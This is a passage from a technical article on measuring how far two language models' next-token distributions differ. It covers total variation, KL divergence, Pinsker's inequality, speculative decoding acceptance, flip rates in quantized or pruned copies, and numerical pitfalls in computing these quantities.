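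No coupling can make both draws equal x with probability greater than min(p(x), q(x)), because each model must still produce x with its own probability. The highest possible rate of matching is therefore the overlap, 1 − TV, which is 98% for A and B and 44% for A and C. Giving both decoders the same random number between 0 and 1 is also a coupling, though not always the best one. With the tokens in their usual order, the draws match 98% of the time for A and B but 42% for A and C.

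*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced speculative decoding, which uses the best coupling to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in a single pass. If the target's distribution is P and the draft's is Q, the decoder accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)) and discards the rest of the draft.

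Since the draft proposes x with probability q(x), the overall chance of acceptance is

Σ q(x) min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(P, Q)

Suppose the target's distribution is A and the draft's is C. The draft proposes the first token 97% of the time, and the decoder accepts it with probability 0.41/0.97, or 42%. The decoder always accepts the other three tokens, so it accepts 0.41 + 0.03 = 44% of proposals overall. The second token is output as an accepted proposal 1% of the time and as a replacement 38% of the time, for a total of 39%, which is its probability under A. The output follows the target's distribution exactly however poor the draft is, though a poor draft makes generation slower.

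*Trees from Marginals* (2026) contrasts this rule with a naive check, in which the target draws its own token and accepts the proposal only if the two match. That check can reject proposals even when the same model makes and checks them, as the 34.5% for A shows. *UniVer* (2026) describes acceptance as an optimal transport problem, the task of moving probability from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, and gives the same optimum of 1 − TV.

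A rejection discards every later token in the draft, so small differences in the acceptance rate compound. If all positions had the same distributions, a four-token draft would yield 0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + 0.98⁴ ≈ 3.8 accepted tokens on average with A and B, and 0.76 with A and C.

The identity is exact at each position, but the average total variation over a fixed text may differ from the average over the positions that decoding visits. Felicio tested this on school mathematics problems with 43 pairs of target and draft models. Total variation under teacher forcing predicted the acceptance probability in sampled decoding with a mean relative error of 1.3% when the drafts were compressed copies of the target, and 1.0% when they were other models.

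### Pinsker's inequality

Many reports give only a KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on total variation, with KL in nats:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

For A and B, the limit is 0.022, close to the true total variation of 0.02. For A and C, KL(A ‖ C) gives a limit of 0.88 and KL(C ‖ A) gives 0.61. Both limits are valid because total variation is symmetric, so the smaller one is more useful.

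The inequality also holds for averages over positions, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. For example, a mean KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token implies a mean total variation of at most 0.1 on the same text.

*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality gives no information when the KL divergence is 2 nats or more, because total variation (TV) can't exceed 1 anyway. In *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, Canonne (2022) argues for the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber bound, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence and is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.6 nats.

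Neither bound works in reverse. If P gives 0.1% probability to a token to which Q gives zero probability, and the two otherwise nearly agree, total variation can be as low as 0.001 while KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite.

### From tokens to whole texts

A language model also defines a probability for every whole text, the product of the probabilities it gives to each token after the ones before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

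log (P(text) / Q(text)) = Σᵢ log (P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / Q(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

Now average both sides over texts that P writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. On the right, take any fixed set of earlier tokens. The next token xᵢ is a draw from P's distribution at that point, so the average of the i-th term is the ordinary KL divergence between the two next-token distributions there. This gives the chain rule:

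KL over whole texts = Σᵢ average, over P's texts, of KL(P(· | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(· | earlier tokens))

A KL divergence that averages 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. For texts of that length sampled from P, the geometric mean of the ratio between their probability under P and under Q is then about 22,000.

The average in KL(P‖Q) must be taken over texts written by P. Suppose two models differ only in how often they open an answer with "Sorry" and in what they write after it. The first opens this way 1% of the time and the second 50%. In the 100 tokens after "Sorry", their KL divergence is 1 nat per token in either direction. Averaged over the first model's texts, the opening adds 0.64 nats and the rest adds 1 nat (1% of 100), for a total of about 1.6 nats. Averaged over the second model's texts, the opening adds 1.6 nats and the rest adds 50, for a total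 of 51.6. A researcher who averaged over encyclopedia articles, where "Sorry" hardly ever occurs, would find almost no difference. That result is correct for the models' predictions on encyclopedia text, but it isn't the KL divergence between the texts they write.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that a model's total log-loss, averaged over texts from a source, equals the source's entropy plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. The entropy is the same for every model, so the model with the lower log-loss is closer to the source. However, the difference in log-loss doesn't measure the distance between the two models. For example, if tokens came from the average of A and B, both models would have the same log-loss even though their top tokens differ.

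Cao and Vempala also combine the chain rule with Pinsker's inequality to limit how well any yes-or-no test can tell the two models apart. If the test is applied to k tokens written after a passage of P's text, and the KL divergence averages κ nats per token, the rate of "yes" can differ between the models by at most √(kκ/2), averaged over starting positions. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 7 percentage points for one token, 32 for 20 tokens, and 100 for 200 tokens, at which point it no longer rules out any difference.

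Total variation does not add up exactly across positions in this way. If one model gave A at every position and another gave B, speculative decoding that checks token by token would accept a whole draft of 100 tokens only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). But the KL divergence between the 100-token texts is 0.1 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation is at most 0.22, and some coupling of the two models' texts would make them identical at least 78% of the time. The acceptance rule is optimal only for one token at a time, and *Trees from Marginals* limits the claim of optimality to single-step drafts.

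### Choosing a measure

Total variation suits questions about sampled output because it gives the smallest share of samples that must change when one model replaces another. KL divergence is the natural choice for questions about log-loss or whole texts. The model whose texts matter is the first argument, P in KL(P‖Q).

Training is a harder case, even when the goal is a high acceptance rate. Training adjusts a model's logits according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each logit. Sharma shows that the total size of the gradient is 2b(1 − b) for total variation and 2(a − b) for KL(target ‖ draft), where a and b are the probabilities that the target and the draft give to the tokens the draft underrates. For target A and draft C, a is 0.59 and b is 0.03, so the sizes are 0.06 and 1.12. Total variation therefore gives almost no correction when the draft assigns very little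 probability to the tokens it should learn.

In Sharma's experiments, total variation matched or beat several published training objectives when the draft model was already trained, but adding a small amount of KL divergence helped substantially when training started from scratch. Sharma's own loss starts close to KL divergence and gradually turns into total variation. In fine-tuning, it raised the average number of accepted tokens by 9.8% compared with the usual cross-entropy loss.

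Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a good choice when neither model is the reference, especially when the distributions contain zeros. Top-k and top-p sampling produce zeros by cutting off less probable tokens. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, A keeps three tokens and C keeps one, so KL divergence with A as the first argument becomes infinite. JS divergence rises only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26 nats.

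Some researchers avoid infinite KL values by raising every zero to a small floor. Zhu and colleagues use 10⁻¹² and rescale the probabilities afterwards. When a model actually excludes a token, the result depends heavily on the floor. KL(A ‖ D) is 15.1 nats with a floor of 10⁻¹² and 7.0 nats with a floor of 10⁻⁶. JS, total variation and Hellinger distance need no floor. Of the three, JS keeps the logarithmic scale and can be read in bits.

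Truncation can also change which models look close, whatever the measure. If we keep only the top token of each distribution, A and C become identical, while A and B share no tokens and have a total variation of 1. After this truncation, total variation averaged over a text equals the flip rate.

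## How a divergence translates into changed choices

Reports on compressed models usually give one figure for how much a copy differs from the original, most often a KL divergence averaged over tokens. The flip rate is more useful to anyone who needs the copy to make the same choices. Felicio tested how well KL divergence and total variation predict the flip rate, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models.

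The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters and come from six families, including Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Felicio altered them in nine ways. Four were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and three were forms of pruning, which sets some parameters to zero. The other two removed whole layers or added random noise to the parameters. The five test corpora were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), English exam questions (MMLU), a mixture of GSM8K and machine-translated MMLU, and two sets of Wikipedia excerpts. In one Wikipedia set, each excerpt was followed by the original model's greedy continuation, and in the other by the article's own text. Felicio then ran each original model and its altered copy on the same text under teacher forcing.

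The flip rate was close to total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a mean total variation of 0.02 corresponds to about 2% of top tokens changing. The flip rate also followed the square root of KL divergence, multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens changing.

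### Where the square root comes from

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and compression raises the second token's logit by 0.1. The log-probability margin between them shrinks by 0.1, total variation is 0.024, and KL divergence is 0.0012 nats. If the logit rises by 0.2 instead, the margin shrinks by twice as much and total variation doubles to 0.049, but KL divergence quadruples to 0.0049 nats.

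KL divergence grows with the square of a small logit change, as it does with small gaps in probability, because it has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions are equal. For small logit changes Δz,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ ½ Var(Δz)

where the variance weights each token by its probability under P.

The flip rate grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance. Suppose 10% of positions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1 nat, and compression moves every margin by 0.2 nats, up or down with equal chance. Then 2% of positions have margins below 0.2 nats, and half of those margins shrink, so 1% of positions flip. Doubling the disturbance raises the flip rate to 2% and quadruples KL divergence, so the flip rate is roughly proportional to √KL.

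Felicio's data fit this account well. In the median copy, 50.4% of shifts at small-margin positions were towards a flip, so the two directions were nearly balanced. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, and many differed reliably from 0.5. The relation held for KL divergences between about 0.001 and 0.25 nats, which covers most copies with 4 or more bits per parameter. Above that range, √KL increasingly underestimated the number of flips. At 2 bits, almost every top token had changed, so the flip rate could barely rise further.

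Because the flip rate scales roughly with the square root of KL divergence, it falls proportionally less than KL divergence does. Quantization-aware training, for example, prepares a model for low precision while it is still learning. Compared with ordinary quantization, in Felicio's tests on three Gemma models, it cut KL divergence to between 29% and 57% of its value, but the flip rate only to between 55% and 77%.

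### How much total variation a flip requires

Let a be the original model's top token at a given position, b its runner-up, and δ = p(a) − p(b) the difference between their probabilities. If the copy has a different top token, the total variation between the two models at that position is at least δ/2, regardless of how they came to differ.

To prove it, call the copy's top token j. Since q(j) ≥ q(a),

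p(a) − p(j) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(j) − p(j)]

Total variation (TV) is the total probability lost by tokens that become less likely, which equals the total gained by tokens that become more likely, so neither bracket can exceed it. The left side is at least δ because p(j) is at most p(b). Therefore, δ ≤ 2 TV.

Under C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the margin between the top two tokens is 0.96, so a copy's total variation from C must be at least 0.48 to change the top token. Under A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05), the margin is only 0.02, and a total variation of 0.01 may be enough.

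The lemma also limits the flip rate over a whole text. Choose any threshold h. Positions with margins below h might all flip. The others can flip only where total variation is at least h/2, and the share of such positions is at most 2 TV/h, or the mean would be higher than it is. Hence

flip rate ≤ (share of positions with margin below h) + 2 TV/h

If 5% of margins are below 0.2 and mean total variation is 0.01, the flip rate can be at most 15%. Real copies flipped far less than such bounds allow, with the median copy reaching 16% of its bound. The lemma doesn't explain why the flip rate and total variation are nearly equal, so something else must.

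### Why the ratio is close to one

When only two tokens compete at a position and their log-probability margin is g, a small shift Δg in the margin moves σ(g)σ(−g)|Δg| of probability from one token to the other, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g) is the top token's probability. This amount is |Δg|/4 at a tie and almost zero at a large margin. Its integral over all margins from zero upwards is |Δg|/2, so if margins are evenly spread at a density of ρ per nat, the mean total variation is ρ|Δg|/2.

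This is also the formula for the flip rate. In the example with 10% of positions per nat and shifts of 0.2, both are 1%. They are equal only on average, because at many positions a little probability shifts without causing a flip, while a few near-ties flip even though the shift there may also be very small.

Real text departs from this picture in two ways. Larger margins are rarer, which pushes the ratio above one, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which pushes it below one. Both effects are stronger where the model is unsure, so they largely cancel. Felicio added simulated random noise to the original models' logits, matching the noise to each copy's KL divergence, and the simulation predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3%. The near-equality therefore depends on compression changing logits much as random noise would.

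A change of temperature is a different kind of disturbance because it moves probability without changing any top token. *TempQuant* (2026) describes a search for the sampling settings that bring a 3-bit copy closest to its original. With the original sampled at temperature 1, minimizing KL(original ‖ copy) selected a temperature of 1.22 for the copy, while minimizing KL(copy ‖ original) selected 0.15 with a top-p threshold of 0.9. The two directions conflict mainly at flipped positions. At these positions, lowering the copy's temperature takes more probability from the original's top token, which raises KL(original ‖ copy). It also takes probability from tokens that are unlikely under the original, which lowers KL(copy ‖ original). Either setting can improve a reported KL figure, but the flipped tokens remain flipped.

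### The same KL divergence on different texts

The KL factor varies fourfold mostly because of the order in which averaging and the square root are applied. Reports average KL divergence over positions, and the reader then takes the square root of that average, but flips follow the square root of the KL divergence at each position.

Imagine two texts with a mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In one, every position has 0.01 nats, so the mean of the square roots is 0.1. In the other, one position in a hundred has 1 nat and the rest have none, so the mean of the square roots is 0.01. The second text would have about a tenth as many flips. Felicio measures this concentration with

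J = (mean of √KL over positions) / √(mean KL)

which is 1 when divergence is evenly spread and falls as it gathers on fewer tokens. The median J was 0.38 on GSM8K, where models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on natural Wikipedia text. Across models and texts, J accounted for 70% of the variance in the (logarithm of the) KL factor.

The ratios in the remaining steps are nearly constant. At a single position, total variation is about 0.47 times √KL, and the ratio of flips to total variation was 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.24 on natural text. Multiplying the medians gives an estimate that, at a KL divergence of 0.04 nats, about 4% of top tokens change on GSM8K and about 9% on natural text.

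*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a reasoning model with its 3-bit copy on mathematics problems. Average KL divergence was highest where the copy wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. These words are a small share of the tokens, but they determine whether the model carries on or starts checking its work.

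Measures proportional to the disturbance at each position avoid the averaging problem. Across model–text pairs, the ratio of flips to total variation varied by a factor of 1.33, and the ratio of flips to Hellinger distance by 1.54. The ratios of flips to the square roots of averaged JS and KL divergence varied more, by factors of 3.6 and 4.0 respectively. Taking the square root of KL at each position before averaging would also work, but published reports seldom use this method.

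Felicio then took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure was smaller for the copy with more flips:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

So KL divergence ranks copies correctly within one report that uses one model and one text, but is unreliable for comparisons across reports. For example, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* gives a KL divergence of 0.017 nats for a 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.024 for a copy of a 70-billion-parameter one made by the same method. Total variation is slightly higher for the smaller model's copy, at about 0.048 compared with 0.046.

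### Tests on new text and new models

A relation found by exploring data may not hold on new data, so Felicio registered predictions before generating two more datasets. The first contained Python programs written by eight of the original models. The exponent stayed near one half for all eight, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05.

The predictions about KL divergence did much worse. The factor calculated from J missed its 15% tolerance for five of the eight models. Felicio had also predicted that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common KL curve, but all eight models deviated by more than that, by up to 43%. The criterion was strict, since only 38% of the original model–text pairs would have met it. But the deviations on code, with a median of 7.5%, were also about three times as large as the earlier ones. The median was 2.7% when total variation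 was used instead of KL divergence. Pruning half the parameters spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so its KL figures understated the number of flips.

The second set used three new models on four corpora. It included released compressed models and copies running on real low-precision software instead of simulations. Of 38 such copies, 37 had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. But on code, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, predictions from total variation were off by 10% to 16%, and those from KL divergence by 34% to 53%. Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10% for total variation. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 remains untested because most of its runs produced invalid numbers.

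### Predicting greedy speculative decoding

In speculative decoding with greedy decoding, the target model accepts a draft token exactly when the two models' top tokens match, so every flip causes a rejection. Under sampling, the acceptance probability equals one minus the total variation distance between the models' distributions. That identity doesn't apply to greedy decoding, so the link between divergence and acceptance had to be tested.

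Felicio tested two Qwen3 target models in twelve target–draft pairings using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Total variation under teacher forcing predicted the greedy acceptance rate with mean errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. The KL formula was off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code.

The prediction treats disagreements as independent, but they come in clusters. In a larger simulated test, it overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs, by about 2 percentage points on average. Speed also depends on a draft's running time, which does not simply follow its size. As a result, the drafts selected by total variation reached 85% to 100% of the best measured speedup, and those selected by KL divergence reached 93% to 100%.

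### Changed choices and accuracy

A changed choice may be better, worse or equally good. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with quantized copies on seven tasks. It counted a flip when an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is not the same as a change of top token. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

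Gains nearly match losses, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one can become right in only one, because wrong answers change more easily. Dutta and colleagues traced this to the margin between a model's top two options. On MMLU, the margin for Llama-2-70B's chat version averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit method, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed, and at least a third of the changed wrong answers would be expected to become right. For a model with 60 right answers out of 100, that means about 3 losses and 2 gains.

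Two models with equal accuracy can get different questions right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both models score 60%, the share of questions they both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

For a benchmark with N questions, the change in score is (gains − losses)/N. Nikolić and colleagues used this to explain why KL divergence, like top-token agreement, stopped ranking quality among the copies closest to the original. In those groups, its rank correlation with gains plus losses was 0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other. Its correlation with the benchmark score was 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. KL divergence tracked how many answers changed, but hardly at all whether they improved. On programming problems that only one of two copies solved, the copy with the lower KL divergence was the one that solved the problem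 in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization*, accuracy near the original falls roughly in line with the rise in KL divergence, which seems to conflict with the result from Nikolić and colleagues. Both findings can hold, because a gradual decline can be real and still too small to rank copies whose scores differ by less than the benchmark's noise. Nikolić and colleagues had only 16 and 17 copies in their near-original groups, and a clear negative correlation returned once they included copies that had lost 2% to 2.5% of the original's score.

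A quantized copy's divergence from the original model can matter even when its accuracy is unchanged. In the same quantization study, a 4.72-bit copy of Qwen3-8B kept the original's accuracy but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens on GSM8K, which makes it more expensive to run. A 5.70-bit copy built to stay closer to the original's distribution showed no increase.

Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods until both copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8, a difference that counting changed tokens could not have revealed.

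A small total variation at one position also doesn't guarantee stable answers. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five models at six precision levels on four benchmarks. It measured total variation only for the first token after each question, and determined the models' answers by comparing the probabilities of complete options. Two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B had almost identical accuracy on MMLU, 32.1% and 32.2%, but their total variation was 0.221 and 0.055. On a yes-or-no test of causal reasoning, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B changed 78% of its answers with a total variation of just 0.030. Its scores are consistent with the model having begun to give the same answer almost every time. A small bias toward one answer can cause this when the two options are close in probability on nearly every question, whereas random noise would push some answers each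 way.

### From altered copies to separately trained models

Almost all of this evidence concerns altered copies of one model, which share nearly all of what the original learned. The lemma and the averaging effect hold for any two models with a common vocabulary, including separately trained ones. The averaging effect is arithmetic, so equal mean KL divergences on two texts can correspond to different numbers of flips whichever models are compared. The square-root relationship is less certain to hold for separately trained models because it assumes a small disturbance. The near-equality of flips and total variation is also less certain because it assumes a disturbance that resembles noise.

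Separately trained models may not be close enough. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte of text between small models that differed only in random seed, and 0.15 to 1.7 between models of different sizes. Their estimate uses the probabilities of whole texts, so it can't be converted into Felicio's nats per token, but it suggests that models diverge more when they differ in size than when they differ only in seed.

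The most direct evidence comes from 20 speculative-decoding pairs in Felicio's study in which the draft was a smaller model from the target's family, sometimes from another generation, instead of a compressed copy of the target. On GSM8K, total variation predicted these pairs' flip rates with a mean error of 3.6%, as good as the 4.3% for compressed copies. The KL formula, with its factor taken from the target's altered copies, erred by 12.5% when Felicio calibrated it on the same task and by 43.5% when Felicio used the target's full reference corpus.

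This is encouraging for total variation, but GSM8K is an easy test for it. When both models are nearly certain of every token, total variation is close to 1 wherever their top tokens differ and close to 0 wherever they match, so its mean nearly equals the flip rate however different the models' training. Models from one family also tend to share a developer and much of their data. On open-ended text, two models from different developers could depart from the ratio in either direction. A and C do so because they are far apart but share a top token, and A and B because they are close but have different top tokens. Counting the flips is safer for such models and takes the same pass over the text as measuring a divergence.

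## Computing and estimating the distance in practice

The formulas for total variation and KL divergence require exact next-token distributions from both models. Researchers who run both models themselves can compute these distributions up to rounding error. An online service may return the probabilities of only a few tokens at each position, or only text. With less information, a researcher needs more text to detect the same difference and may miss small differences.

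### With both full distributions

When two models share a vocabulary and a researcher can run both, the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose documents like those the models will handle, and tokenize each one once.
2. Run both models over the tokens with teacher forcing, on the same hardware and software and with the same batch size, and read the logits.
3. Convert the logits to FP64, a 64-bit number format, and compute log p(i) = z(i) − log Σ exp(z(j)). Subtract the largest logit from all of them first to keep the exponentials from overflowing.
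4. Compute the divergence at each position.
5. Average over positions, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the documents differ.

Full logits take up a lot of space. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logits for 128 responses of 1,024 tokens took up about 13 GB, even in a 16-bit format. To save space, a program can process one document at a time and discard its logits after computing the divergences.

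The last step needs care because positions in the same document are not independent. If a document is in a language that one model handles badly, the divergence will be high throughout. Let document d have n(d) positions with divergences that add up to S(d), and let m be the average over all N positions. With D documents, the standard error is

SE = √( D/(D − 1) × Σ (S(d) − m n(d))² ) / N

Suppose four documents of 1,000 tokens each have mean KL divergences of 0.005, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.015 nats. Their average is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.0022. If single positions have a standard deviation of 0.03 nats, treating all 4,000 positions as independent would give a standard error of 0.0005, less than a quarter as large. When comparing two copies of a model, it is better to compute the difference between their divergences on each document before averaging, because hard documents tend to raise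 both divergences.

### Rounding errors in KL divergence

The KL divergence between two similar distributions is a small difference between larger numbers. If P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.501, 0.499), the first token contributes −0.000999 nats and the second 0.001001, so the total is 0.000002. An error of 0.2% in either contribution is as large as the total and can make the computed divergence negative, even though the true value never is.

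PyTorch, the library that most researchers use for this calculation, does return negative values. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and its compressed copies, using 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For one 8-bit copy, the results in FP16 were:

| Calculation | Error in mean KL | Tokens with negative KL |
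|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's function, from probabilities | −19.0% | 30.2% |
| Corrected function, from the same probabilities | +16.5% | 16.9% |
| Corrected method, from logits | 0.0% | 0% |

The corrected function added no rounding error, but it couldn't undo the error from rounding the probabilities to FP16. PyTorch's default setting gave an even worse result because it averages over vocabulary entries as well as positions, which made the value so small that FP16 rounded it to zero.

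Replacing negative values with zero, as PyTorch users have often been advised to do, raises the average because it removes errors in only one direction.

Yang and colleagues' method avoids the problem by rearranging the sum. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so adding q(x) − p(x) to every token's term leaves the total unchanged. Each term becomes p ln(p/q) − p + q, which is never negative, so the terms can't cancel each other. In the example, they are 0.000000999 and 0.000001001. The method computes ln(p/q) from differences between the two models' logits, before any rounding to probabilities. For most comparisons, converting the logits to FP64 before the softmax should be enough.

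These errors can change which layers engineers choose to compress. Engineers sometimes compress one layer at a time, measure the KL divergence each time, and leave the most sensitive layers uncompressed. When Yang and colleagues did this at 8 bits, the true values for the 28 layers were between 0.00004 and 0.00026 nats. PyTorch's function gave a negative mean for 24 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. The most common setting still selected the right layers. Another PyTorch function in BF16 gave the worst result, with four of the eight selected layers wrong, which raised the finished model's divergence by 9.8%. The errors were largest for the copies closest to the original, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats is less trustworthy than one of 0.02 nats.

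### Exact ties

Computing the softmax in higher precision can't restore the precision lost when a model has already rounded its logits. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits that should be 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. The program then breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the lower token ID, and the flip rate partly depends on that rule.

Ties can be common enough to matter. If the top logits lie in this range and 10% of positions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1 nat, about 0.6% of positions will have an exact tie. By comparison, the 5.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B had a flip rate of 1.9%. Computing the final logits in FP32 removes most ties. Otherwise, a researcher can report ties separately or count a match whenever the two models' sets of top tokens overlap.

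Rounding also adds to the KL divergence. With steps of 0.125, independent rounding in both models adds at most about 0.001 nats at positions where the probability is spread over many tokens, and less where the models are confident.

### Identical weights, different distributions

Two runs of the same model can differ by more than this. Fuadi and colleagues ran unchanged models in BF16 on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210, two graphics processors of similar age:

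| Model | Identical logits | KL divergence (nats) | Same top five in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 8B | 9.3% | 0.0071 | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 0.0002 | 80.3% |
| OLMoE | 14.2% | 0.0002 | 69.6% |

Changing only the hardware caused a divergence for Jais more than a third as large as the 0.017-nat divergence between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-bit copy. Someone who ran the original on one processor and the copy on the other could mistake much of the hardware's effect for an effect of compression.

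The share of identical logits is nearly the same for Jais and Llama, but their KL divergences differ by a factor of 32. The share is also a poor guide to improvements. Doing the calculations for Jais in FP32 took about three times as long and cut the KL divergence by 37%, but the share of identical logits rose only from 9.3% to 11.2%.

Fuadi and colleagues found that the two processors gave different results partly because their built-in instructions for multiplying matrices add up products in different orders. When they made both processors add the products one at a time in a fixed order, all 15,552 results in their test agreed exactly.

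Differences also arise on a single processor. Several kernels (the low-level programs that carry out each operation) can implement the same formula. Wu and Xu (2026) compared two attention kernels on 500 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. One rounds the attention weights to BF16 partway through, and the other keeps them in FP32 until the end. The top token differed on 8.0% of prompts. When everything ran in FP32, the two kernels' logits agreed to within 0.0001. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top token on 1.0% of prompts.

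Wu and Xu also prove limits on the effect of such differences. If no logit changes by more than e, then at temperature 1 total variation is at most e/2 and KL divergence is at most e²/2. The change in batch size moved the most affected logit by 0.28 on average. For a prompt where the largest change is 0.28, total variation can't exceed 0.14 and KL divergence can't exceed 0.0392 nats. The true values are usually much smaller, since the most affected logit may belong to a token that neither run is likely to produce.

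A useful control is to compare the original model with itself under two set-ups that should be equivalent. Yang and colleagues compared token-by-token generation with a single pass over the whole text, and found a KL divergence of 0.0011 nats in BF16 and 0.00002 nats in FP16. A divergence of 0.001 nats between a BF16 copy and its original may therefore be no larger than the divergence between two equivalent set-ups of the original.

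### With only the top few probabilities

Many online services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that, as of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, several other services returned them for the top five or only the top one, and some returned none.

The safest approach is to keep the tokens whose probabilities are available from both models and pool the rest into a single "other" entry. For A = (0.41, 0.39, 0.15, 0.05) and C = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), keeping the first two tokens gives (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) and (0.97, 0.01, 0.02). Total variation is still 0.56, and KL(A ‖ C) falls slightly, from 1.56 to 1.54 nats. Pooling can cancel differences within the tail but can't enlarge them, so it never increases either measure.

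The error also has an upper limit for total variation, though not for KL divergence. The pooled calculation gives the value for tails that overlap as much as possible. If they don't overlap at all, total variation is higher by the smaller of the two tail probabilities. For A and C that is 0.02, so the true value must be between 0.56 and 0.58. Averaging the smaller tail probability over all positions gives the largest possible error for the whole text.

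Another common approach is to drop the tail and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This can hide a difference completely. Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.2. After rescaling, both models give them 0.67 and 0.33, although total variation is at least 0.3. Rescaling can also exaggerate a difference. If the two tokens have probabilities 0.11 and 0.09 under one model and 0.09 and 0.11 under the other, and every other token has the same probability under both, total variation is 0.02 before rescaling and 0.10 after.

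### Distances between whole texts

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is a sum over too many texts to list, so researchers estimate it from samples. The plain Monte Carlo estimator samples texts from the first model, P, and averages log(P(text)/Q(text)) over them, where Q is the second model. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a more stable estimator based on Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed. This estimator still samples texts from the first model, but at each position it adds the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of the log-ratio for the sampled token.

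In an example with two-token texts, the models have distributions A and C at the first position. If the first model generates the vocabulary's first token at that position, both models have the same distribution at the second. Otherwise, with probability 0.59, their distributions are A and C again. By the chain rule, the true divergence is 1.56 + 0.59 × 1.56 = 2.48 nats.

If the first model writes the second vocabulary token and then the third, the plain estimate is ln 39 + ln 15 = 6.37 nats, and the Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 1.56 + 1.56 = 3.12 nats. If the text instead starts with the first vocabulary token, that token contributes ln(0.41/0.97) = −0.86 nats to the plain estimate and 1.56 nats to the Rao–Blackwellized estimate.

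| From a single text | Plain Monte Carlo | Rao–Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Standard deviation | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Chance of a negative estimate | 41% | 0% |

It would take about 18 texts with the plain estimator to match the precision of one text with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is still somewhat random because the sampled tokens determine which later positions it includes.

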